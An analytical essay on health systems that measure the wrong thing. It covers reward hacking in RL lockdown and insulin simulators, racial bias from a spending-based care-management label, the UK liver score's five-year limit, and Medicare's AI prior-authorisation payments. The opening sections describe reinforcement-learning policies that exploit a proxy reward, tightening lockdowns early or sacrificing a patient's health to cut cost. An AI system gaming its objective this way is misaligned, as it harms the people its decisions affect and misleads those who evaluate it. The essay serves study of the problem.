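Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, print the formulas for both objectives. The one without political cost is

reward = −10C − 0.1 × (s ÷ 4)^1.5 − 0.02 × |s − s′|

where

- C is the fraction of the population in critical condition today. If 1% of people are critically ill, this term subtracts 0.1.
- s is today's stage, from 0 to 4. The stage term is the same as in the original simulator, so a day at stage 4 costs 0.1.
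- s′ is yesterday's stage. Moving by one stage in either direction costs 0.02.

A day of full lockdown therefore lowers the reward as much as having 1% of the population critically ill for a day. Unlike the original reward, this one counts every critical patient, whether or not the hospital has a bed.

The true reward subtracts one more term, which applies only on days when the government moves up a stage:

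political cost = 10 × ((0.005 − ρ) ÷ 0.005)²

Here ρ is the fraction of the population that was infected, critically ill or dead on the previous day. The political cost is zero if ρ is 0.005 or more. Below 0.005, it grows with the square of the shortfall, reaching 10 points when ρ is zero.

Ten points is a large penalty on this scale, equal to 100 days at stage 4 or the whole population being critically ill for a day.

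### One early tightening

Suppose one person in the town of 1,000 is infected and nobody is critically ill or dead, so ρ is 0.1%. The government is considering moving from stage 0 to stage 1.

The comparison between the two objectives depends on what the move achieves. This example assumes that it reduces critical illness by 0.2 percentage points for 20 days, or two fewer critical patients on each of those days. That figure is invented and doesn't come from the simulator. The example also assumes that the town stays at stage 1 for the 20 days, and it ignores the slight discount that training usually applies to later rewards.

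| Item | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Less critical illness | 10 × 0.002 × 20 | +0.40 |
| Moving up one stage | 0.02 × 1 | −0.02 |
| Twenty days at stage 1 | 0.0125 × 20 | −0.25 |
| **Total without political cost** | | **+0.13** |
| Political cost | 10 × (0.004 ÷ 0.005)² | −6.40 |
| **Total with political cost** | | **−6.27** |

A policy trained on the proxy would make this move, unlike one trained on the true reward. To break even under the true reward, the move would have to prevent 667 patient-days of critical illness. That means 33 fewer critical patients every day for 20 days, in a town with ten hospital beds.

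The political cost falls quickly with waiting, to 3.6 when two people in 1,000 are affected, 1.6 at three, 0.4 at four and zero at five. The true reward therefore works much like a rule against tightening restrictions until about five people in 1,000 have been infected. Kompella and colleagues had built a similar rule into their own experiments by hand, with the government doing nothing until at least five of the 1,000 residents were infected.

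The formula adds a political cost for raising restrictions but not for keeping them high, so a government that reached stage 4 during an outbreak could stay there long afterwards at no further political cost. At a given level of infection, every step up also carries the same penalty, whether it asks sick people to stay at home or closes every office in town. And because ρ includes the dead, whose number never falls, the political cost disappears permanently once five people in 1,000 have died.

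### Did the policy keep restrictions high?

Some later papers that reuse this task describe the proxy-trained policy quite differently from Pan and colleagues. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a policy that keeps lockdown restrictions high even when infection rates are low. In Pan and colleagues' account, the larger network tightened restrictions early but kept them low on average.

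A caption in the original paper may partly explain this. Under their graph of the lockdown results, Pan and colleagues write that the larger policy maintains a low regulation stage, and in the next sentence that "regulations are high" although there are few public signs of infection. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to the average over the whole run and the second to the early days of an outbreak. Someone who relied only on the second statement would arrive at the later description.

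Both descriptions may also be accurate, because they concern different policies. Pan and colleagues compared networks of different sizes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues followed a later set-up from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), in which training starts from a *reference policy*, a known and tolerable way of deciding. For lockdowns, the reference policy was a network that imitates a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments used during the pandemic. A policy that starts by imitating real lockdowns and then trains for a limited time might well keep some of their strictness.

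The scores don't show which behaviour lowered the true reward of the policies trained on the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues report a median true reward of −29.6 for these policies, −12.3 for the reference policy and −2.7 for policies trained on the true reward. If these are plain sums of the daily rewards, four steps up when one person in 1,000 is affected would subtract 25.6, which could explain the gap of about 27 points between the proxy-trained policies and those trained on the true reward. Staying at stage 4 for all 192 days of a run would subtract 19.2, so it could also explain much of the gap.

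In the formulas, both objectives apply the same penalty for staying at a high stage, so leaving out political cost gives a policy no direct reason to stay there. Under the proxy, a day at stage 4 makes up for its penalty only if it keeps at least 1% of the population out of critical condition, now or later. A policy that stayed there without that benefit would score poorly even on the proxy. That would be a training failure, like the flu forecast that underestimated demand for beds, and a better optimiser would correct it. The missing term does explain early tightening, which a better optimiser does more of.

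The summary table in the 2026 paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describes the formula without political cost as encouraging strict lockdowns even when infections are low, but the formula in the appendix subtracts points for strictness. The appendix also includes a plain-language version of the objective, under which society should stay as open as possible. The table seems to describe a policy that someone observed or expected, rather than the objective itself.

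Pan and colleagues' account is therefore safer to rely on for the effect of political cost. Laidlaw and colleagues' scores are good evidence that training on the proxy can produce a policy much worse than the reference policy, which is how they define reward hacking, but not of how often this happens, since the team deliberately chose training settings under which it would. That was reasonable for testing regularisation, a remedy that penalises a policy for straying too far from the reference policy.

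Their definition also shows how a proxy can look sound before it is optimised. They require it to correlate with the true reward only in the situations that the reference policy encounters. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the two can differ by any amount in other situations, and that an optimiser is likely to find its gains there. If past governments had rarely tightened restrictions when one person in 1,000 was infected, their records would contain few days on which the proxy and the true reward disagreed.

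### Was it wrong to tighten early?

So far, "true reward" has meant the reward Pan and colleagues defined, and by that standard the larger network failed. But its town had few people in intensive care and spent little time under heavy restrictions. Many epidemiologists would call that a success, and some would say the political term is at fault.

There is a serious case for including political cost. Pan and colleagues' reason is that restrictions without clear signs of infection may provoke unrest. The simulator leaves out this reaction, since its people almost always obey. In a real town, people who saw no point in a rule might ignore it and be slower to follow the next one, so both the early measure and later ones would achieve less than the simulator predicts. A penalty for tightening early is a crude way to account for this.

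The government's evidence is also weak at this point. In the simulator, one in 1,000 tests of uninfected people comes back positive. If one person in 1,000 is infected, about half of the positive results from random testing will be false. People can reasonably ask for better evidence before they accept limits on their freedom, even if all of them would comply without it. Proportionate restriction and consent both depend on reasons that the public can examine.

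The main objection to the penalty is that it is largest when prevention is least disruptive. Stage 1 closes nothing. If it stops an outbreak, the town never needs stage 4, and the people who resented the early rules are spared much harsher ones. But they never see the epidemic that was prevented, so the most effective measures do the government the most political damage. In a city of a million people, the penalty would discourage any tightening until nearly 5,000 had been infected, and some of them would die because the government waited.

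The right way to handle political cost also depends on what it stands for. If it stands for falling compliance, it would be better to change the simulator so that compliance depends on how people see the threat. Early measures would then succeed or fail on their results, and a separate penalty would count the same problem twice. If it stands for the public's right to an explanation, a government can meet that by explaining its decisions, publishing its data and consulting people, but none of this raises a policy's score in the formula. If it stands for a government's popularity, many people would say that it shouldn't be weighed against lives at all, although a government that loses office can't protect anyone.

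Public acceptance seems to belong in the decision, but this formula represents it poorly. When one person in 1,000 is affected, the formula penalises asking sick people to stay at home as much as 640 patient-days of critical illness. It would take strong evidence about public attitudes to justify that weighting, or the same penalty for closing offices.

Other researchers have represented the public's patience in a way that gives nearly the opposite advice. Iannucci and colleagues use a penalty that can grow the longer a restriction lasts and the more severe it is, so a short, mild, early measure is penalised less than a long lockdown that starts late. Their approach assumes that people get tired of restrictions, whereas the earlier one assumes that people object most to restrictions they see no need for. They say that principled penalties of this kind are hard to design because losses to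 society are hard to quantify, and they leave policymakers free to change the reward function.

Neither reward formula directly penalises deaths. Both subtract points while a patient is critically ill and stop when the patient recovers or dies. A death counts only through ρ, where it lowers the political cost of further tightening. The "true" reward would therefore also be misspecified as a health ministry's objective.

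### Insulin, with the roles reversed

Pan and colleagues' insulin task is a starker example of the same point. The proxy was medical risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced medical risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues calculated that, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the larger network's treatment cost more overall. Its policy therefore scored worse on the true reward, even though the patient was healthier.

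Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but swapped the two objectives, making health risk the true reward and cost the proxy. The policy trained on cost did much worse than a reference policy that imitates a conventional insulin controller, with a true reward of about −599,000 compared with −73,000. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the same swap in their 2025 paper and describe the resulting policy as sacrificing the patient's health to save money.

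The cost formula in the 2026 paper shows how this can happen. At every five-minute step, it charges $0.32 per unit of insulin, plus about 13 cents if the patient's blood sugar is below 70 milligrams per decilitre. It adds a huge penalty if the patient dies but nothing for high blood sugar. The cheapest treatment is therefore to give very little insulin and let blood sugar stay high, provided the patient survives the simulation. The formula is a poor measure even of cost, since years of high blood sugar lead to complications that are expensive to treat.

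Swapping the roles was sensible, because most people would rather judge an insulin policy by health than by that formula. But no experiment could have shown that it was correct. A doctor could use this simulator to show that a policy trained on cost is reward hacking, and a patient who can't afford the insulin could use it to show the same of a policy trained on health. Each would be right, given their own true reward. Settling this means deciding how much the patient's money should count against their risk, and the patient seems to have a better claim to decide that than the programmer.

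The 2026 paper comes close to this view. It tests EARS, a method for learning an objective from people's preferences, and for each simulator it uses two formulas as the goal EARS should recover. For insulin, one formula is health risk and the other is cost. For lockdowns, one includes political cost and the other leaves it out. Pan and colleagues used the formula without political cost in 2022 as an example of a flawed proxy, but here it serves as a true reward.

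## Measuring the wrong thing in systems that were used

The designers of a simulator know the true reward because they write it themselves, but nobody has written one for a hospital. To show that a system in use measures the wrong thing, someone has to compare its choices with a separate measure of what people want from it, and the records needed for that comparison usually belong to the system's owner.

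### Spending as a stand-in for illness

American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give people with several serious illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments to help them avoid emergencies. Places are expensive, so they use software to score patients and concentrate on those with high scores. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used scoring algorithms. They cite an industry estimate that tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year. Unusually, they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and records of the patients' later health.

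The algorithm's stated goal is to predict complex health needs. Its *target label*, the recorded quantity it learns to predict, is total medical spending over the coming year. It uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and past costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. For anyone above the 55th, it gave the patient's doctor some background information and asked whether the programme would help.

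There were reasons to use spending as the measure. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. Laboratory results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia. Earlier research links a diabetes gap of that size to a 30% difference in death rates.

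However, the score predicted spending almost equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

An invented example shows how accurate forecasts of cost can produce this bias. One patient lives near a specialist clinic and costs $2,500 a year for each chronic illness. Another works shifts an hour from the clinic, misses appointments and costs $2,000 a year for each. The first patient costs $10,000 a year with four illnesses and the second costs the same with five, so a perfect forecast of spending would give them the same score.

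In the hospital's records, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis, which is consistent with getting care late. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, jobs, distrust and the way doctors treat Black patients, but they can't separate the effects of these with their data.

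Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify, but a count of the patients selected would not have shown this. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and nearly 18% of the group that the hospital selected automatically, so a manager checking for fair representation might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. They were over-represented because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for white patients. The disparity was visible only when comparing patients with equal scores.

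To estimate how many places Black patients lost as a result, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure probably overstates what a new label could achieve, because the swaps rely on the illnesses patients had in the year the algorithm was predicting, which no algorithm could know in advance. In a second, more realistic experiment, the team trained three new algorithms in the same way but with different labels, then tested them on patients left out of the training data. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

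| Target label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic illness | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict illness instead of total spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those ranked as highest risk. Overall accuracy changed much less, so a hospital comparing the algorithms on accuracy alone could have chosen any of them without noticing this difference.

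The doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, barely more than the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide and found the same bias. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with equal scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper came out in 2019, they still aimed to improve the product itself.

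The manufacturer's check is a strong replication because the manufacturer had no interest in finding a fault. Outsiders can't fully repeat the original study because the patients' records are confidential, so the team published an artificial dataset that imitates them. Later work mostly accepts the finding and builds on it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients are selected when the label is biased, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a way to detect the biased label from only 1,024 patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved spending as a label, because spending is reliable and easy to measure.

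How ill patients are still differs from how much the programme would help them. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients gain most from extra care, but a nurse may do more for someone with two controllable illnesses than for someone with six advanced ones. SAHELI's designers avoided this assumption by estimating how much a call would change each mother's listening. A count of illnesses also depends on diagnoses, and Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits, so their doctors may have missed some illnesses. If so, the racial gap in illness was wider than recorded.

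### A five-year limit in the UK's liver score

The hospital already had the diagnoses, so it could have used a better label straight away. The designers of the UK's liver score wanted to count the years of life a transplant adds, but those take decades to observe.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced a national scheme for offering donated livers in March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives its aims as gaining more years of life from donated livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, explains that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need. A formula now ranks most adult patients across the country for livers from donors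 with brain death.

The formula gives each patient a Transplant Benefit Score for each liver. It uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient, according to Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The score is the difference between two predictions, both of which stop after five years:

score = expected years alive with this liver − expected years alive without a transplant

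Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, quote the explanation that the limit was set because five-year data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. The effect is easiest to see with two invented patients.

| | Patient aged 60 | Patient aged 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, with transplant | 4.4 | 4.6 |
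| Years alive out of the next five, without | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| **Score** | **2.9** | **1.6** |
| Years alive over a lifetime, with transplant | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Years alive over a lifetime, without | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **12.4** | **31.5** |

The younger patient would gain two and a half times as many years, but the older one gets the liver. This would be true even if the younger patient's transplant were certain to succeed, because surviving all five years would give them a score of only 5 − 3 = 2.

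About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so almost everyone is expected to live around 4.5 of those five years with one. The score therefore ranks patients mainly by how soon they are predicted to die without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, because the main argument for the new score was that it would also consider survival after the transplant.

They also recount a *Financial Times* investigation from November 2023. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, had learnt by accident that the score existed. Her doctors knew little about it and could not override it. She discovered how it treated age from a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who was one of Attia's co-authors.

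Later modelling supports the complaint. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a submission from patient charities, quotes a finding that older patients who are not yet ill enough to join the list can have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group had warned through official channels about the five-year limit.

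Whether the limit is a mistake depends partly on which aim comes first. It is clearly too short for counting years of life, so for that aim it is a misspecification of scope. It makes more sense for preventing deaths on the waiting list, because a 60-year-old with 18 months to live is in more immediate danger than a 28-year-old with several years left.

The results on waiting-list deaths are mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The share has since ranged from 6% to 12%. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly. The median age of people joining the list has stayed at about 55, but livers have moved from younger patients to older ones, and death rates have become more even across ages. Some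 people would consider that fair, although it isn't the result to aim for if the goal is to maximise life-years.

The Lancet analysis by Attia and colleagues concerned a different fault. In the scheme's first three years, patients with liver cancer rarely received a liver through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as those with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they died or deteriorated. To find out why, the team added cancer to simulated patients with liver disease and recalculated their scores. This lowered the patients' chance of an offer, because the formula predicted that they would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer.

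This is a failure of prediction, and even someone who fully accepted the five-year objective would want to correct it. The scheme has separate equations for patients with and without cancer, each based on a different group of people. Narayanan and colleagues suggest the error may have arisen because the cancer group was younger or healthier in other ways.

Transplant clinicians in Leeds and London replied in the same journal with *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, the clinicians argued that young patients with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the new score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. These reasons could justify giving such patients lower priority, but they don't explain why a patient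 with cancer should be predicted to live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it.

NHS Blood and Transplant responded mostly by adjusting the score. It had already re-estimated the formula in October 2022, which Narayanan and colleagues describe as a correction of the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. Neither change removed the five-year limit. The developers briefly discussed the limit in a 2024 paper but, as Narayanan and colleagues point out, didn't mention its effect on younger patients.

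According to the British Liver Trust, a full review then considered whether to keep or change the scheme, with NHS Blood and Transplant's senior managers making the final decision. Patients and charities heard the draft recommendations in September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* strongly agrees that the scheme has to change. Around the end of that year, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 Lancet analysis, and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Work on changing the scheme was therefore only beginning at the start of 2026, more than ten years after the patient group's warning.

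### Vaccines at Stanford and relief money for hospitals

Much simpler formulas can go wrong in the same ways. When Stanford's hospitals received their first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, the stated plan was to start with staff who cared for patients in "higher acuity settings", meaning the sickest patients (Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit*). An algorithm ranked staff using points for age and assigned location, such as a nursing unit, according to an email quoted in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). Residents, who are doctors in training, got no points for location because they had no assigned one, and they got fewer points for age because they were young.

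The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020) reports that Stanford had about 1,300 residents and fellows, and that only seven of the first 5,000 or so doses went to them. Some senior doctors working from home did get doses. More than 100 residents protested. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), the chief residents wrote that they understood the hospital had identified the error on the Tuesday and decided not to revise the list before its release that Friday. Stanford's leaders apologised, then dropped the algorithm and gave more doses to residents and fellows (The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*).

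Complete records would have solved only part of the problem. With a ward on file for each of them, residents would have gained points for location but still been disadvantaged by their age. The hospital's stated criterion was who was treating the sickest patients, and age is a poor guide to that, although it is a good guide to who is likely to die of COVID-19.

The US government's relief money for hospitals in 2020 was meant to pay for dealing with COVID-19 and to replace lost income. The formula for distributing it relied mostly on past revenue. *Allocation of COVID-19 Relief Funding to Disproportionately Black Counties* (Kakani, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) compared the money with local needs. Two of the researchers, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, had also worked on the care-management study.

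According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), the counties with the highest share of Black residents received more funding per resident than other counties ($506 against $380). But among counties with the same funding, those with disproportionately large Black populations had more COVID-19 and hospitals in worse financial shape. As with care management, the totals alone did not show this disparity. "You shouldn't need to be in worse health to get the same funding," Kakani told reporters (BloombergQuint's *U.S. Covid Funding Flaw Shortchanges Hospitals in Black Communities*).

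Past revenue is a reasonable measure of how much a hospital stands to lose when routine operations stop. It is a bad measure of how many COVID-19 patients the hospital has to treat, because hospitals earn less from patients with poor insurance or none, however sick those patients are.

The government partly made up for this with separate payments to hospitals that had many COVID-19 patients. Without them, hospitals that treat a large share of Black residents would have received substantially less than others, according to research described in Fierce Healthcare's *COVID-19 relief fund distribution fell short for hospitals treating Hispanic, underinsured*. *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* covers later rounds, which also gave extra money to hospitals with thin margins and many patients who couldn't pay. In its sample of 555 hospitals,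 those with extra funding received about $100,000 per bed, and the rest received about $45,000.

### Paying reviewers from the spending they avert

Medicare, the US public insurance for people who are over 65 or have disabilities, is testing a system whose success is measured in money. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states in January 2026. Six technology companies use AI to help check requests for services such as spinal steroid injections and nerve stimulators before Medicare pays for the services. The test is due to run until the end of 2031.

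CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites a law that allows such tests in order to reduce spending while preserving or improving the quality of care. Some Medicare spending is wasteful. Government inspectors warned that spending on skin substitutes, one of the services under review, had grown by nearly 700% in two years (CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*).

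The May 2026 version of CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025) sets out how the companies earn their money. For each refusal that qualifies, a company receives

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends on the service in that area. The discount removes savings that Medicare's existing checks would have produced anyway. The quality multiplier is 100% for companies that earn at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for those between 60% and 84%, and 90% for those below 60%.

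If the benchmark is $2,000 and the discount is 10%, a company with the highest quality score earns $450 for a refusal, and one with the lowest score earns $405. Neither earns anything for an approval. The quality score therefore changes the payment by at most $45, while refusing instead of approving raises it by at least $405.

The model has other safeguards besides the multiplier. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a qualified clinician to review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician at the company, which must pay for each new review. The company is paid only once per patient for a given service, and it loses the money if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the programme. Doctors and suppliers can skip the reviews if they have made at least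 ten requests and at least 90% were approved.

These rules work well against wrong refusals that someone contests. But if a doctor or patient gives up, the refusal still counts as averted spending, even if the care was necessary. The process can be tiring enough to make people give up. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, told reporters he had spent ten hours on the road to get one injection under the new system. His clinic then asked him to come back to fill in another form, and he hasn't gone.

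Critics doubt that the human reviewers offer much protection. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that busy clinicians may defer to the software and that outsiders can't inspect the companies' proprietary tools. The care-management study gives some support to the worry about deference, since its doctors did little to correct the scores, although they were deciding whom to help rather than whom to refuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records and has received about 1,800 pages. It says the records show that CMS asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or corrective plans in the first three months because of delays, technical failures and poor communication.

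Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of the test, said in a statement quoted by CBS News that it aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". Health economists writing in The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims* note that the companies earn more when they refuse more, but think the test could save money and spare patients unnecessary treatment if Medicare monitors it closely.

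The best evidence so far is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, relative to their earlier levels (HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026)). Services that don't need approval showed no significant change, so the reviews probably caused the drop. Neprash says the study doesn't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The payment formula doesn't distinguish between the two either, unless someone challenges a refusal or an audit finds a mistake.

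Total savings may also be modest. Skin substitutes account for most of the spending under review, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* attributes much of the growth in spending on them to rising prices, which reviewing requests does not lower. CMS has separately standardised what it pays for skin substitutes and expects this to cut spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026.

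### Why these cases give no rate of failure

Five cases can't show how often health systems measure the wrong thing, because people learned of each one only when somebody looked. To find the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital willing to share its records, Meredith needed a web calculator, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation needed a lawsuit. Stanford's residents could spot it more easily because they knew who was working on the wards and could see who was getting vaccinated. Most patients can't make that comparison. Someone who never gets a call from a care-management nurse can't tell that a score was the reason, and may not know that the programme exists.

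The sample is also skewed in the other direction, because a formula that works as intended rarely makes the news. To estimate how often these systems measure the wrong thing, researchers would need a list of the systems in use and a way to check a random sample of them against something other than their own target labels. The Society of Actuaries' evaluation covered ten widely used algorithms, but it measured how well they predicted cost, which the algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues does well.

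## What is lost when health benefits are added up

Even if a health service knew exactly how much each treatment would help each patient, it would still have to combine those benefits into one number before it could rank treatments, usually by adding them up. A sum treats benefits as interchangeable, whoever receives them, so people can agree with every figure in it and still reject the result.

### How to count a QALY

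Health economists usually add up quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). To score the quality of each year, they ask patients to fill in a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, everyday activities, pain and anxiety. A table called a value set converts the answers into a number, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. The numbers come from surveys in which members of the public say, for example, how many years of life they would give up to avoid each state.

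Suppose two people have the same fatal infection and the hospital has one dose of the drug that cures it. Either would live ten more years with the drug and die within days without it. Apart from the infection, one has a disability that gives them a quality-of-life score of 0.5, and the other is in full health.

disabled patient: 10 years × 0.5 = 5 QALYs

patient in full health: 10 years × 1 = 10 QALYs

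When only one of two patients can get a life-saving drug, a hospital that maximises QALYs chooses the patient who would return to full health over the one with a disability, although the drug works equally well for both and the disabled patient may want to live just as much. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because the patient first has the bad luck of being disabled and then loses the drug as a result. Better data might reduce the problem, since many disabled people rate their own lives higher than the public does, but it wouldn't remove it.

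Health services use this arithmetic to decide how much to pay for treatments, and rarely to choose between two patients. A service that pays up to £30,000 per QALY would pay up to £300,000 for a drug that gives a patient ten extra years in full health, but only up to £150,000 if the patient will stay disabled and those years are weighted at 0.5.

Treatments that improve quality of life have the opposite effect. Pain relief that raises someone's score from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years produces 3 QALYs, while a person in full health would gain none. Maximising QALYs therefore directs money towards disabled people when a treatment can reduce their disability, and away from them when it can only keep them alive.

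The choice of value set also affects which treatments appear to be good value for money. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service in England should pay for new treatments, recommended a new value set in August 2026, according to Wailoo's *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (2024, updated 2026). NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* describes a test of the new set on 39 earlier decisions. Cancer medicines appeared to be better value for money than before, while medicines for other conditions that improved quality of life without extending life appeared to be worse value.

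### Oregon's list

Oregon tried to use this kind of arithmetic to decide what its public insurance would cover. In the late 1980s, Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes, covered only some of the state's poor. John Kitzhaber, a doctor who led the state senate, wanted to cover everyone below the poverty line and to pay for it by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would decide how far down the list to fund.

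Hadorn's *Oregon priority setting process* describes the standard theory, which divides the cost of each service by the health it should produce. Paying first for the services with the lowest cost per unit of health gets the most health out of a fixed budget. The Oregon commission's first list, in 1990, used this approach and ranked surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill, at about the same level as caps for damaged teeth.

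| | Cost | Gain in quality | Years it lasts | QALYs | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,000 | 0.7 | 48 | 33.6 | $119 |

One operation costs as much as 105 caps, and 105 caps produce as many QALYs as saving the woman's life.

The commissioners found these orderings unacceptable and abandoned the method. Some commentators blamed the data, much of which was poor. David Hadorn, a physician, argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1991 that the method itself was at fault. People feel a duty to save someone whose life is in danger, called the rule of rescue, and they don't accept that enough small benefits to others can outweigh it. Hadorn seems right that better data would not have been enough. Accurate costs might have moved tooth caps down the list, but if benefits are simply added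 up, caps will rank as high as saving a life whenever they are cheap enough.

The commission's next method sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories, with treatments that bring full recovery from a potentially fatal condition near the top. Hadorn notes that cost no longer counted directly. The commission also drew on 47 community meetings, which more than 1,000 people attended, and on a telephone survey that asked Oregonians to rate life with various symptoms and limitations.

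Oregon needed federal permission for the plan, and in August 1992 the federal health department refused it, saying that the ranking would conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The department objected that the survey ratings reflected an assumption that a disabled person's life is worth less. Oregon removed the ratings and ranked treatments again, relying mainly on how well they prevented death and on the commissioners' judgement. The federal government approved the plan in 1993, and it began in 1994.

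### The case for counting

Oregon was already setting priorities before it drew up its 1990 list. It kept Medicaid affordable by leaving many poor people without cover, and nobody had to explain why one person's tooth cap came before another's surgery. Critics could attack the list because the commission had written it down. Callahan argues in *Setting Mental Health Priorities* that the greatest value of formal priorities is that they keep people aware of the need to make comparisons when resources are scarce.

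QALYs also treat patients equally in one sense. A year in full health counts the same for a cleaner as for a banker, and the patient's fame or skill at lobbying makes no difference. Under NICE's manual, committees must give all QALYs equal weight unless they have good reason not to. They must also consider patients who will lose out if the money goes to a new drug. Those patients rarely have anyone campaigning for them because nobody can tell in advance who they are.

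This is a good defence against anyone who would rather not rank treatments at all, but it works less well against someone who accepts ranking and wants a different formula. Weighting each QALY equally does not mean weighting each person equally, as the example of the two patients with the infection shows, and a service can publish a weighted sum as openly as an unweighted one.

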